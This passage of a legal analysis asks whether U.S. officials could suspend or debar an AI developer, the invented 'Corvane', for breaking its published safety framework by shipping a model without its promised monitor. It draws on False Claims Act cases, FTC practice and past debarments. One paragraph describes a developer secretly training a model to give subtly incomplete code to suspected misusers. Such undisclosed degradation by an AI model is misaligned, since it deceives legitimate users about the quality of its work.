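| What happens | Does it satisfy (a)(3)? |
|---|---|
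| Officials send a letter, serve a subpoena or file a complaint | No, because no court has decided anything |
| The FTC issues a consent order | No, because the FTC is an agency, not a court |
| A federal court approves an agreed order in an FTC lawsuit | Uncertain, because there may be no finding that a statement was false |
| A state court finds a public nuisance but no deception | No, though the official could consider (a)(5) |
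| A state court finds that the developer misled the public with literally true statements | Doubtful, because the statements were not false |
| A state court finds that the developer made false statements | Yes, most clearly if it knew they were false |
| A court convicts the developer of lying to a federal agency | Yes |

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, in which the company agrees to conditions, usually without admitting that it broke the law. If the company later violates the order, the government can seek civil penalties in federal court, which can lead to a civil judgment. Facebook agreed to an FTC privacy order in 2012. The government later accused it of violating the order, and in 2020 a federal court approved a settlement that included a $5 billion penalty. It could take years for a dispute over a safety framework to go through the same steps, and an official who waited for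 the outcome would be delayed as long.

A developer might object that (a)(3), like (a)(5) on its narrow reading, covers only crimes. The objection is weaker against (a)(3), because many false statements are not crimes and paragraph (a) expressly accepts civil judgments. A finding that the developer knowingly made a false statement would weaken the objection further, so an official should look for one even though the Unfair Competition Law does not require it.

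If California won a judgment against Corvane over the sentence in its release report, the official could use (a)(3). The court would have found the sentence false, and SB 53's good-faith exception would probably have required the court to consider what the chief executive knew. If Corvane had instead signed an FTC consent order about the same sentence, the official would have to rely on another cause and prove the facts independently.

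Allegations may support a suspension before judgment. An indictment for making false statements would be enough. A civil complaint alone would not, but the evidence behind it might be adequate if the official obtained and checked it.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC opened an investigation earlier in 2026 into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 14 October the FTC sent the two developers civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a person familiar with the investigation told Axios that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and requires marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives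 testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception claim. To prove it, the agency would compare the companies' statements to customers about their safeguards with their internal records.

A deception case would also fit the past views of FTC chair Andrew Ferguson better than one based on unfairness, the other branch of section 5. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented two years ago when the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and he objected to penalising a developer because others could misuse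 its tool. A false statement about a safety framework raises neither problem, because the developer itself makes the statement and the FTC need not prove injury.

#### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Arnold & Porter explain that the FTC would treat a company as potentially deceptive if, without telling users, it steered a model's answers towards objectives they had not requested and would not expect. Ordinary errors would not count. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

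The proposal is mostly about ideological bias, and its main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But some safety measures also change a model's answers without the user's knowledge. A developer worried about cyberattacks might train its model to give subtly incomplete code when a request looks like misuse, because an open refusal would prompt the attacker to try again. A legitimate user whose request was flagged by mistake would get worse code and believe it was the model's best attempt. The FTC could call that an undisclosed objective.

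A developer could therefore comply with its framework and still face a claim of deception. If the framework described the practice, the developer could cite that as disclosure, although the FTC might answer that few users read the framework. Openly blocking a request carries much less risk, so Corvane's monitor should be safe from such a claim if it tells users when it has refused them.

State law would not excuse a developer that failed to disclose altered outputs. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the risk for developers that alter outputs to comply with state AI laws without clearly saying so. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, though it does not itself require altered outputs. A developer that had promised in its framework to degrade certain answers would have to keep the promise and disclose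 it prominently.

The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC appears not to have adopted the statement. The proposal has drawn strong opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the government making itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). Arnold & Porter expect companies to argue that choices about a model's output are protected speech. Even if adopted, the statement would only describe how the FTC intends to use section 5, so a debarring official could not treat a departure from it as a proven deception.

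### False claims for payment

Lying to the government is usually more serious for a contractor than lying to the public. Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to an agency is a federal crime. If the agency asked Corvane whether the monitor was running and an executive who knew the truth answered yes, prosecutors could charge that lie by itself. A conviction would satisfy (a)(3) and probably (a)(1).

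The government more often relies on the False Claims Act, a civil statute that applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. A violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a member of Corvane's safety committee could start a case without waiting for the agency.

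The words "causes someone else" matter for developers that sell through resellers. If Corvane gave a reseller a false attestation about its monitor, and the reseller passed it on to the agency and billed for the model, Corvane could be liable for the reseller's invoices even though it had no contract with the agency.

#### Express certifications and promises

The simplest case is a signed certification. If Corvane certifies in April that its framework's safeguards are running and then sends an invoice, the certification is false and Corvane knows it. A false statement that wins the contract can also make later invoices fraudulent. The Supreme Court took a similarly broad view of criminal fraud in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), holding that a contractor who lies to obtain a contract can commit fraud even if it does not intend to cause the customer financial loss.

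Suppose Corvane's proposal instead says it *will* follow its framework. That promise is fraudulent if Corvane already intends to break it. If Corvane changes its mind six months later, it has broken the promise but did not lie when it made it. A federal appeals court relied on this distinction in *O'Donnell v. Countrywide* (2016) when it threw out a penalty of more than $1.2 billion over home loans. It held that a deliberate breach of contract is not fraud unless the company intended to deceive when it made the promise. An official would want dated evidence of that intent, such as a message from before the proposal saying that the monitor would never be ready.

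#### Implied certification after Escobar

A company can also violate the False Claims Act by requesting payment without disclosing what it did wrong. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a mental health clinic billed Medicaid for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications or supervision. The clinic's bills used codes for particular services and kinds of staff.

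The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false by implication if the company makes specific representations about what it provided but does not disclose that it broke a material legal or contractual requirement, which makes those representations misleading half-truths.

A framework that is not part of the contract will rarely meet the second condition, because a developer that breaks it has not breached a requirement. SB 53 could supply a requirement for a large developer, but the government would still have to show that the state's rule mattered to its decision to pay. The government's case is strongest when the contract itself requires the monitor.

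The first condition depends on the invoice. If Corvane bills for "monitored access", it has made a specific and false representation. A bill for "model access, April" is less clear. The Fourth Circuit took a broad view in a comparable case, *Badr v. Triple Canopy* (2017). A security company had billed the government for guards at an air base in Iraq who had not passed the marksmanship test that the contract required, and it was accused of falsifying their scorecards. The court held that the bills could be false even though they did not mention marksmanship, because anyone reading them would assume that the guards met the contract's basic requirements. An agency could argue the same about a bill for a model that the contract requires to have a monitor.

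#### What the company knew

Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance of the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about drug prices, the Supreme Court held that whether a company acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed. The Court rejected the pharmacies' argument, based on *Safeco v. Burr*, that a reasonable reading of the rules protected them regardless of what they believed.

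A disputed framework is more dangerous for a developer that bills the government, because its defence can depend on what it believed the text meant. Suppose a contract required OpenAI to follow its framework, and OpenAI certified compliance on its reading that only models with long-range autonomy need misalignment safeguards. If OpenAI sincerely held that reading, it would have a good defence. If its employees had always believed otherwise and adopted the reading only for the certification, the ambiguity of the text would not be a defence.

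#### When the agency knows and keeps paying

A false statement violates the Act only if it is material, meaning that it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. In *Escobar* the Court called this standard "demanding". A requirement is not material just because the government labels it a condition of payment, or because the agency could have refused to pay had it known the truth. If an agency pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

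*Harman v. Trinity Industries* (2017) shows that the government's response to alleged misconduct can decide a case, even one about safety equipment. Trinity made the end pieces of highway guardrails and changed their design without telling the Federal Highway Administration. A jury found against it, and the trial court entered a judgment of $663 million. But the agency had learned of the allegations and confirmed that the guardrails were still eligible for federal money. The Fifth Circuit overturned the judgment because the government's conduct showed that the change was not material.

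Suppose Corvane's agency learns in June that the monitor is missing and pays the July invoice anyway. Corvane would cite that payment as evidence that the agency never cared about the monitor. The agency could weaken that argument by objecting in writing, withholding part of the payment or setting a deadline for the monitor. It might also explain that it could not replace the model quickly without interrupting important work. Courts have been more forgiving when they were unsure what an agency knew when it paid, and an agency that has only read a news article about an alleged breach does not know that the breach happened.

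The government can pursue a developer for misstating its compliance even if nobody has misused the model. In 2025 Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with cybersecurity weaknesses and misrepresented their security. The Justice Department said the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Illumina did not admit liability.

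If the government won such a case against Corvane, the official would have the strongest available cause for debarment. The judgment would be for a false statement under (a)(3), and very likely also for fraud connected with a public contract under (a)(1).

### Failing to report a violation

An official can sometimes debar a contractor without waiting for a judgment. Paragraph (b)(1)(vi) allows this if one of the contractor's principals knowingly fails to make timely disclosure of credible evidence of certain violations. These include violations of the False Claims Act and of federal criminal laws on fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery and gratuities. The evidence must be connected with the award, performance or closeout of a government contract or a subcontract under it. The duty to disclose lasts until three years after final payment.

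A principal is an owner, officer, director or someone with similar management responsibility, such as the head of a division. An engineer who notices that a safeguard is missing is probably not a principal, but the vice-president who receives the engineer's report may well be one.

The official must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that a principal had credible evidence and knowingly failed to disclose it in time, but does not have to prove in court that the company violated the False Claims Act. When the government adopted this cause in 2008, it replaced an earlier draft's "reasonable grounds to believe" with "credible evidence" to give companies time to look into a suspicion before reporting it. The FAR does not specify how long that may take. A company could easily defend spending a few weeks checking logs, but not sending invoices for another six months after the checks were complete.

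The same failure to disclose is also a cause for suspension, so it could allow an official to suspend the company during an investigation. A breach of contract alone would not allow this.

Suppose the contract requires the monitor, and in May Corvane sends its first invoice as if it had complied. The chief executive, who is a principal, already knows that the monitor was not ready and so now has credible evidence of a false claim. If Corvane tells the agency promptly, (b)(1)(vi) no longer applies, although the official could still consider the contract violation. If the chief executive says nothing and the invoices continue, the official has cause for debarment without any court judgment.

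Corvane might reply that the monitor was immaterial, so there was no violation to disclose. That would be hard to believe if the company had told its staff to keep the agency from finding out. The defence would be stronger if the contracting officer had seen the committee's record in April and raised no objection.

This cause is unlikely to apply without a contract term or a statement to the agency, even if Corvane lied to the public. A misleading sentence on a website may violate SB 53 or the Unfair Competition Law, but a principal is not required to report violations of either law.

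## How the catch-all cause has been read and used

In the base version of the invented case, Corvane violated no contract term or statute and made no false statement about its compliance. The only cause left is the catch-all in section 9.406-2(c), which covers any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects present responsibility. The 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations already had nearly the same sentence. But courts have said much more about the procedure an agency must follow than about which conduct is serious or compelling, so any account of the cause has to start with its text.

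### What the words require

Paragraph (c) of *9.406-2 Causes for debarment*, unlike the other two paragraphs, does not specify a court ruling or a particular kind of conduct. Read literally, it can apply even if a company has broken no contract or statute.

A company could argue for a narrower reading, because courts sometimes limit a general phrase to things that resemble the specific items before it. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court read a statute this way that made it a crime to "otherwise" obstruct an official proceeding. The preceding clause concerned tampering with records and other evidence, so the Court held that the general words covered only interference with things used in the proceeding. By the same reasoning, "any other cause" might mean only another crime, fraud or broken legal duty.

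But in *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008) the Court read "any other law enforcement officer" to cover all law enforcement officers, although the statute had just mentioned customs and excise officers. That approach suits the catch-all better. The listed causes range from bribery to unpaid taxes and drug-free workplace violations, but each may show that the government cannot rely on the contractor. Paragraph (c) expressly requires that connection to reliability, so a court has less reason to add another requirement. Still, nearly every listed cause involves breaking a law or a contract, so an official who debars a contractor for anything else should expect to explain why.

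Another limit comes from the rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one, which the Supreme Court applied in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012). The published FAR allows debarment for delinquent federal taxes above $10,000, so an official should not be able to avoid that threshold by calling a $4,000 tax debt "serious or compelling".

It is less clear whether the rule stops an official from using the catch-all for bribery or false statements when there has been no conviction or judgment. A company could argue that it does, because paragraph (a) requires a conviction or judgment for those wrongs. The better answer is that it does not. Paragraph (a)'s requirement still has a purpose, because a conviction or judgment spares the official from proving the facts, which an official relying on paragraph (c) must do.

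The FAR defines neither "serious" nor "compelling". Because they are joined by "or", a cause needs to be only one of them. "Serious" most naturally describes how grave the conduct was, while "compelling" describes how strong the reason is for acting on it. A moderate fault might become compelling if the company knew about it for years and refused to correct it.

The cause must also affect present responsibility. Under paragraph (a)(5), an offense must affect it "seriously and directly", but paragraph (c) omits both words. An indirect effect may therefore be enough, provided the cause itself is serious or compelling. The words "so" and "that" link the two parts of the test, so a serious cause is not enough if it has no bearing on present responsibility. For example, a fatal accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented is serious, but it gives the government little reason to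 distrust the contractor.

The word "present" also matters. The Congressional Research Service cites *Roemer v. Hoffman* (1976) for the principle that an official should ask whether the contractor is responsible now, despite past misconduct. In *Lion Raisins*, an agency lost on this point because it relied on old evidence after awarding the company five more contracts.

### Notice and a chance to answer

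Before 1964, courts generally treated government contracts as a privilege, and contractors had little protection if an agency stopped dealing with them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., changed that in *Gonzalez v. Freeman*. The Commodity Credit Corporation, part of the Department of Agriculture, had debarred the Thos. P. Gonzalez Corporation without written notice of the charges or a chance to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Judge Warren Burger wrote that even if a company has no right to a contract, the government cannot arbitrarily declare it ineligible.

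The court also found that the agency had no regulations authorising debarment for the alleged offenses or setting standards for the decision. The catch-all is at least a published regulation, but a company might argue that it gives so little guidance that nobody could know in advance what it prohibits. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency because the broadcasters had no fair notice that a brief expletive or moment of nudity could break the rules.

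That argument would be strongest against an agency that debarred a company for conduct it had long tolerated in others. It is weaker where any contractor would have known the conduct was wrong. The government could also reply that debarment protects it from future harm, and that the company has a chance to respond before the final decision.

When the cause is broad, the facts stated in the notice matter more. In *Transco Security v. Freeman* (1981), another federal appeals court held that GSA had given a company inadequate notice of its suspension because GSA had mentioned billing irregularities without identifying the contracts or the approximate dates. A notice that described a company's conduct only as "serious or compelling" would give the company even less information.

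The catch-all was one of the causes in *Friedler v. General Services Administration et al* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Ariel Friedler founded Symplicity, which sold software to universities and the federal government. Between 2007 and 2011 he conspired to break into password-protected computers to learn about competitors. He pleaded guilty in 2014, and GSA suspended him the same day.

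That November, GSA sent Friedler a notice of proposed debarment citing both paragraph (a)(5) and the catch-all. The only facts it gave were the conviction and the conduct behind it. During negotiations, he gave up voting control of his shares and accepted limits on his contact with the company. In September 2015 GSA debarred him for nearly four years, adding accusations that he had disobeyed an instruction to stay out of Symplicity's offices and had broken an agreement not to do government-related work while suspended.

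GSA argued that these were extra facts supporting a longer debarment, not new causes. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson rejected the argument because the FAR requires notice of the conduct as well as the cause, including when an official extends a debarment. GSA could have debarred Friedler for the conviction alone, but she could not conclude that it would have. She found that the lack of notice was not harmless and sent the case back to the agency.

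Under *Friedler*, an official who cites the catch-all for one set of facts must give new notice before using it for another. Judge Jackson did not decide whether breaking an agreement with GSA could itself be a serious or compelling cause, so the decision limits how officials can use paragraph (c) but does little to settle what conduct it covers.

### Review in court

A company can challenge a debarment in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court will set the decision aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law, but it will not decide afresh whether the company is trustworthy. The Supreme Court said in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must consider the relevant evidence and rationally explain how the facts support its choice.

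Under this standard, a court would probably give an official considerable room to decide what is serious or compelling, but would expect a reason tied to present responsibility. *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) also requires the court to judge the decision only on the grounds the official gave at the time. If the official called the conduct reckless but never explained why it made the company unreliable, government lawyers could not supply that explanation in court.

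The written record matters even more because agencies seldom hold fact-finding hearings. According to Sacilotto, many have no administrative law judges or similar staff to conduct them, and most cases are handled through written submissions and meetings. A company that wants a court to consider a document should give it to the official before the decision.

The official's purpose can also affect whether a court upholds a debarment. In *IMCO v. United States* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld one but indicated that it might have ruled differently if the agency had meant to punish the contractor. A company debarred under the catch-all could search the record for signs that the official meant to punish it, such as ignoring everything it had done to correct the problem.

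An agency cannot avoid these requirements by quietly refusing a company every contract. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), an Air Force contracting officer found a dairy company nonresponsible because of irregularities in its bills. A second officer relied on that finding to reject the company for another contract. Nobody had told the company about the allegations. The court called this a *de facto* debarment, an exclusion without the formal process, and held it improper.

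Court review is harder to get before the agency makes its final decision. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires final agency action, which *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) defined as action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A proposed debarment under the FAR has immediate consequences, but the agency is still deciding. A company might therefore lose months of contracts before a court considers whether the catch-all applies.

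*Defying Debarment* (2018), a note in the George Washington Law Review, discusses *Friedler* alongside *Inchcape*, a challenge to a Navy suspension, as part of a change in the case law. Neither case defines "serious or compelling".

### Large companies excluded since 2002

Agencies have excluded several well-known companies over misconduct that had little to do with how well they performed their contracts. In each case the government also had evidence that someone had broken the law, so these cases are weaker examples of the catch-all than they might seem.

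| Agency action | Reason for it | Had a law or contract been broken? |
|---|---|---|
| GSA suspends Enron, March 2002 | The energy company had collapsed after hiding debts and overstating its profits | Evidence pointed to securities fraud, and courts later convicted several executives |
| GSA suspends Arthur Andersen, March 2002 | Enron's auditor had shredded documents about its client | A grand jury had just indicted the firm for obstruction of justice |
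| GSA proposes to debar WorldCom, July 2003 | The telephone company had misstated its accounts by about $11 billion, and GSA doubted its controls and ethics | Yes, securities law; a court had approved a penalty settlement earlier that month |
| The Air Force suspends three Boeing units, July 2003 | Employees had allegedly taken a rival's trade secrets | The Air Force said that Boeing had seriously violated federal law |
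| The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspends BP, November 2012 | The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill | Yes; BP had agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes |

Only the notices could show which paragraphs the agencies cited, but each agency could have relied on a more specific cause than the catch-all. An indictment for obstruction is a straightforward basis for suspending an audit firm that destroyed records. EPA attributed BP's suspension to a "lack of business integrity", which resembles the wording of the suspension rules' counterpart to paragraph (a)(5).

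The Boeing case was the most closely related to government purchasing. The Congressional Research Service recounts allegations that former Boeing employees had conspired to steal trade secrets from Lockheed Martin while the companies competed for a 1998 rocket launch contract. Theft is a listed cause, and using a rival's secrets to obtain a contract could also be fraud. The Air Force lifted the suspension in March 2005.

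WorldCom is the most useful comparison for the catch-all. After the company deceived its investors, GSA excluded it from federal contracts, concerned that it might lack the controls and ethics the government expects of a supplier. GSA ended the exclusion in January 2004 through an administrative agreement. It did not have to show that WorldCom had provided bad telephone service. But a court had already dealt with the fraud, so the case is weak support for debarring a company that has broken no law.

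The Arthur Andersen case shows a risk of relying on criminal proceedings. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had misdescribed to the jury the intent required for a conviction. By then the firm had lost almost all its clients and staff.

### Research misconduct

The Department of Health and Human Services has used the catch-all in the Nonprocurement Common Rule, which has almost the same wording as the FAR's. In one case, its Office of Research Integrity (2025) found that Ryan Evanoff, a former scientific assistant at Washington State University, had intentionally falsified or fabricated six DNA sequences in the records of research funded by the National Institutes of Health.

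The department proposed to debar Evanoff under both the catch-all cause and the cause for a serious violation of a public agreement. He did not contest the proposal within 30 days, and the department debarred him for three years from 16 June 2025. The debarment covers federal contracts as well as grants.

Inventing data can fall under both causes, for different reasons. The scientist has failed to do the work the grant paid for, and has also shown that the government cannot trust their future results. The second reason would still apply if a court decided that the scientist was not personally bound by the grant's terms, which makes the catch-all a useful fallback. But federal regulations prohibit research misconduct and set out how to investigate it, so the department was not enforcing a rule that Evanoff or his university had written. Evanoff did not contest the case, so no court considered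 whether the catch-all would have been enough alone.

Other scientists have challenged their debarments and lost. In *Brodie v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2011), the federal district court in Washington, D.C., upheld the department's findings against a former University of Washington researcher who had used false data in grant applications and papers, along with his seven-year debarment. Those findings were also based on the federal misconduct rules.

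### The National Academies dispute

A dispute that began in 2026 comes closer to involving a self-imposed policy. The National Academy of Sciences is a private institution that Congress chartered to advise the government. It and its sister academies, together called the National Academies, publish the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. The edition released on 31 December 2025 was the first to include a chapter on climate science.

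Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual* reports that dozens of state attorneys general complained about the chapter in January. The Federal Judicial Center soon removed the chapter from its version of the manual, but the Academies left it on their website. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, who wrote the chapter, said that scientists and judges had reviewed it and that it met the same standards as every other chapter.

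#### The attorneys general's letter

The Montana Department of Justice (2026) sent a letter on 11 March in which 24 state attorneys general asked the secretaries of transportation, defense and energy to investigate whether to suspend or debar the Academies. The attorneys general cited the "serious or compelling" cause in both the FAR and the Nonprocurement Common Rule. The three departments together gave the Academies $124 million in contracts or grants in 2024.

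The attorneys general relied heavily on the terms of an $875,000 National Science Foundation (NSF) grant that helped pay for the manual. NSF requires grantees to avoid or disclose financial interests that could significantly affect their work. The letter alleges that one of the manual's funders had also supported climate lawsuits. It adds that one author's supervisor, Michael Burger, represents plaintiffs suing oil companies, and that the authors copied much of the chapter from an article they wrote with him.

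If the Academies concealed a conflict that the grant required them to disclose, the government would have an ordinary case of a broken agreement. The copying is less damaging because a footnote in the letter quotes the chapter's acknowledgement that it adapted and excerpted the earlier article.

The complaint about peer review depends on a disputed reading of NSF's requirement that grantees conduct peer review with "the highest ethical standards". The attorneys general say grantees should therefore include reviewers with dissenting views on climate science, but the words they quote do not mention such reviewers. An official would have to decide whether the Academies had violated the requirement or merely interpreted it differently from their critics.

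The attorneys general also accuse the Academies of violating their statutory duty to "report on any subject of science". They say this duty includes objectivity, partly because the Academies describe objectivity as a core value. They are trying to turn an organisation's own standard into a legal obligation. The argument is weak because the quoted statute does not specify how many viewpoints a report must include.

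Elsewhere in the letter, they list public commitments that the Academies allegedly broke, such as promises to provide impartial analysis, avoid sponsors that could be seen as advocates and use a diverse group of reviewers. They list these mainly to persuade Congress to investigate. Their argument for suspension or debarment relies on the grant and the statute, so even these critics apparently preferred not to rest the case for exclusion on broken promises alone.

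They also suggest that misstatements in the chapter may be research misconduct, and cite *Brodie* and a December 2025 decision, *Frech v. Department of Health and Human Services*, as examples of courts upholding exclusions on that ground. The comparison would require proof of something like fabrication or falsification, and a one-sided summary of published research is not the same as invented data.

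#### The president's directive

House Republicans sent a similar request to the administration in May. On 19 July President Trump ordered a suspension and debarment investigation in a Truth Social post, calling the National Academies' work on climate "fraudulent, biased, and misleading" (Clark and Harvey, 2026, *Trump threatens National Academies with debarment. Here’s what it is*).

A debarment case normally starts inside an agency. *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* (Callen and Robbins, 2026) uses the directive to discuss how an organisation should respond when the threat comes from the president instead. Robbins, a former acting debarring official for the Air Force, told the Federal News Network in *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026), "It gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion".

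The Academies could argue that a debarring official who simply followed the president's orders had not exercised the discretion that the FAR requires. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that an attorney general could not dictate an immigration board's decision when regulations required the board to use its own judgment. The case is only a partial analogy, because it did not involve an order from the president, who has constitutional authority over the executive branch.

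In Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science*, the law professor Dan Farber argues that none of the usual causes for debarment is present and that the president's motive is ideological. He thinks a debarment would be hard to defend in court, but worries that judges might not act soon enough to prevent lasting damage. About 70% of the Academies' funding comes from federal grants and contracts. Farber may be too quick to rule out the usual causes, since an undisclosed conflict could violate the grant's terms. His point about motive is stronger, because the president condemned the chapter before any agency had established the facts.

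#### Where the dispute stands

On 7 August the Academies took the chapter off their website and announced an independent review of how they produced it. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports that the review was due to finish by autumn and would not consider the validity of climate science.

The House Judiciary Committee released an interim staff report on the chapter at the end of September. Pielke, a critic of the chapter, says in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* (2026) that the report's documents confirm his complaints about advocacy. He calculates that more than 40% of the chapter's text on extreme weather attribution was copied from the earlier article. An agency could use the committee's findings as leads, but an official would still have to connect them to a cause for exclusion.

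The dispute was continuing at the end of September, and no agency appears to have issued a notice of suspension or proposed debarment. The Academies have faced political pressure to withdraw their work, but no official has had to say which cause applied. No court has tested the attorneys general's reading of the catch-all.

### ATI Government Solutions v. SBA

In another 2026 dispute, the government has already excluded ATI Government Solutions, a Maryland technology contractor owned by the Susanville Indian Rancheria, a Native American tribe. ATI took part in the 8(a) programme, through which the Small Business Administration (SBA) helps disadvantaged small businesses win federal contracts.

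On 20 October 2025 the activist James O'Keefe published a hidden-camera video in which an ATI employee said that the company did about 20% of the work on its contracts and subcontracted the rest. The head of the SBA, Kelly Loeffler, reposted the video within hours and announced an investigation. The next day the SBA suspended ATI from federal contracting (Kovar, 2026, *Solution Provider Accuses SBA, Administrator Kelly Loeffler, Of ‘Brazen Abuse’*). It later suspended six affiliated companies. ATI says four of them had never bid for or held a contract.

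ATI sued the SBA and Loeffler in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 22 October 2026. It makes several claims:

- O'Keefe edited the video deceptively and falsely presented a junior employee as a senior executive;
- the SBA suspended ATI without contacting it first, and someone at the agency leaked the notice to O'Keefe;
- when the SBA identified its evidence in November 2025, it named only three videos, two of which were not yet public;
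- the SBA misunderstood a corporate structure that it had itself approved.

ATI attributes hundreds of millions of dollars in lost business to the suspension. The SBA told Kovar that it does not comment on active litigation, so these are one side's allegations.

ATI is accused of breaching a legal duty, since small businesses that win reserved service contracts generally may not pass more than half of the money to firms without the same status. If ATI hid such a violation to obtain contracts, the SBA could rely on fraud and would not need the catch-all. The dispute is mostly about whether the videos were "adequate evidence". An employee's recorded admission is some evidence, but an official should check it against contracts, invoices and subcontracts, which the SBA could have obtained.

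A year after the suspension began, the SBA extended it by six months, although no legal proceedings had begun. The FAR allows this if a senior Justice Department official requests it. ATI says no prosecutor has asked it for information, and infers that the SBA still has no evidence except the videos. That may be wrong, since investigators do not have to tell a company what they are doing. The Justice Department can also block a fact-finding hearing in a suspension case if the hearing would harm an investigation. A company can therefore remain excluded for 18 months without seeing all the evidence against it.

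The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its decision could clarify how much an agency must check before suspending a company over a public accusation. That would matter for any suspension under the catch-all, where the official has to establish both what happened and why it is serious enough to justify suspension.

### Exclusion for breaking a self-imposed policy

None of these exclusions rests solely on breaching a policy that an organisation wrote for itself. Enron, Andersen, WorldCom, Boeing and BP all faced evidence of illegal conduct. Friedler had a criminal conviction, and the promises he allegedly broke were conditions of his dealings with GSA. Evanoff violated federal research rules, and the SBA accuses ATI of abusing a federal programme. The Academies' critics complain of broken public commitments, but they also allege violations of a grant and a statute, and no agency has adopted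 their argument.

The catch-all may cover such a case even though there is no precedent. Agencies settle many debarment cases, and there is no court decision when a company accepts exclusion. Officials may also prefer causes that are easier to defend. But an official who debarred a company only for breaking its own policy could cite the text of paragraph (c) but no clear example.

No agency appears to have suspended or debarred an AI developer for breaking its safety framework. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, but it used a different power from debarment and was objecting to restrictions the company had insisted on keeping.

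## Whether a breach alone could meet the catch-all cause

With no clear example to follow, an official who wanted to debar Corvane in the base version of the invented case, for the breach alone, would have to argue from the text of paragraph (c). The case for debarment would run as follows:

1. Corvane knowingly broke a published promise about safety.
2. The promise guarded against grave harm.
3. Breaking it shows that the government cannot rely on Corvane's word or its internal controls.
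4. The government depends on both when it buys from Corvane.
5. The breach is therefore serious, and it affects Corvane's present responsibility.

This argument is an inference from the FAR's text and from decisions about other kinds of misconduct.

### A broken promise or a change of mind

Corvane could deny that it broke a promise. It wrote the framework itself, nobody paid for it, and it could rewrite the text at any time. On this view, Corvane simply changed its mind about its own policy when it made the April release, which was not dishonest.

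But the freedom to revise the framework also counts against Corvane, because it could have deleted the sentence about the monitor in minutes and instead left it online. Corvane also told nobody that it had changed course, though developers can plan for such changes. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but says that OpenAI would first acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

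The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that, even without a promise, if you have led people to expect you to do something and have good reason to believe they will suffer a significant loss if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. Warning them in time will often be enough. If the agency had known that the monitor was missing, it could have restricted its staff's access to the model or installed its own filter. So even if the framework was only a statement of intent, Corvane had a reason to warn its customers before it released the model.

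The chief executive may have forgotten about the website. That would suggest that Corvane had weak controls, rather than that it was dishonest. The catch-all in paragraph (c) can cover either, because unlike (a)(5) it does not require a lack of integrity or honesty. The official should still decide which to allege before sending the notice, because Corvane would need different evidence to answer each charge.

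### Danger without damage

Nobody has used the model in an attack, so Corvane could argue that the official is treating a hypothetical danger as a grave one. It might also argue that delaying its model would have protected no one, because other developers already sell equally capable models without a monitor.

The FAR does not generally require damage for debarment. Under *9.406-2 Causes for debarment*, a conviction for attempting to obtain a public contract by fraud is a cause, although a failed attempt may cost the government nothing. Sacilotto lists "actual or potential harm" among the factors that the 2025 amendments told officials to consider. Officials use those factors to decide whether to debar a company after they have found a cause, so the list is only indirect evidence of what makes a cause serious. Still, if potential harm matters at that stage, it probably also bears on seriousness.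 If officials had to wait for an attack before acting, they would also be too late to prevent it.

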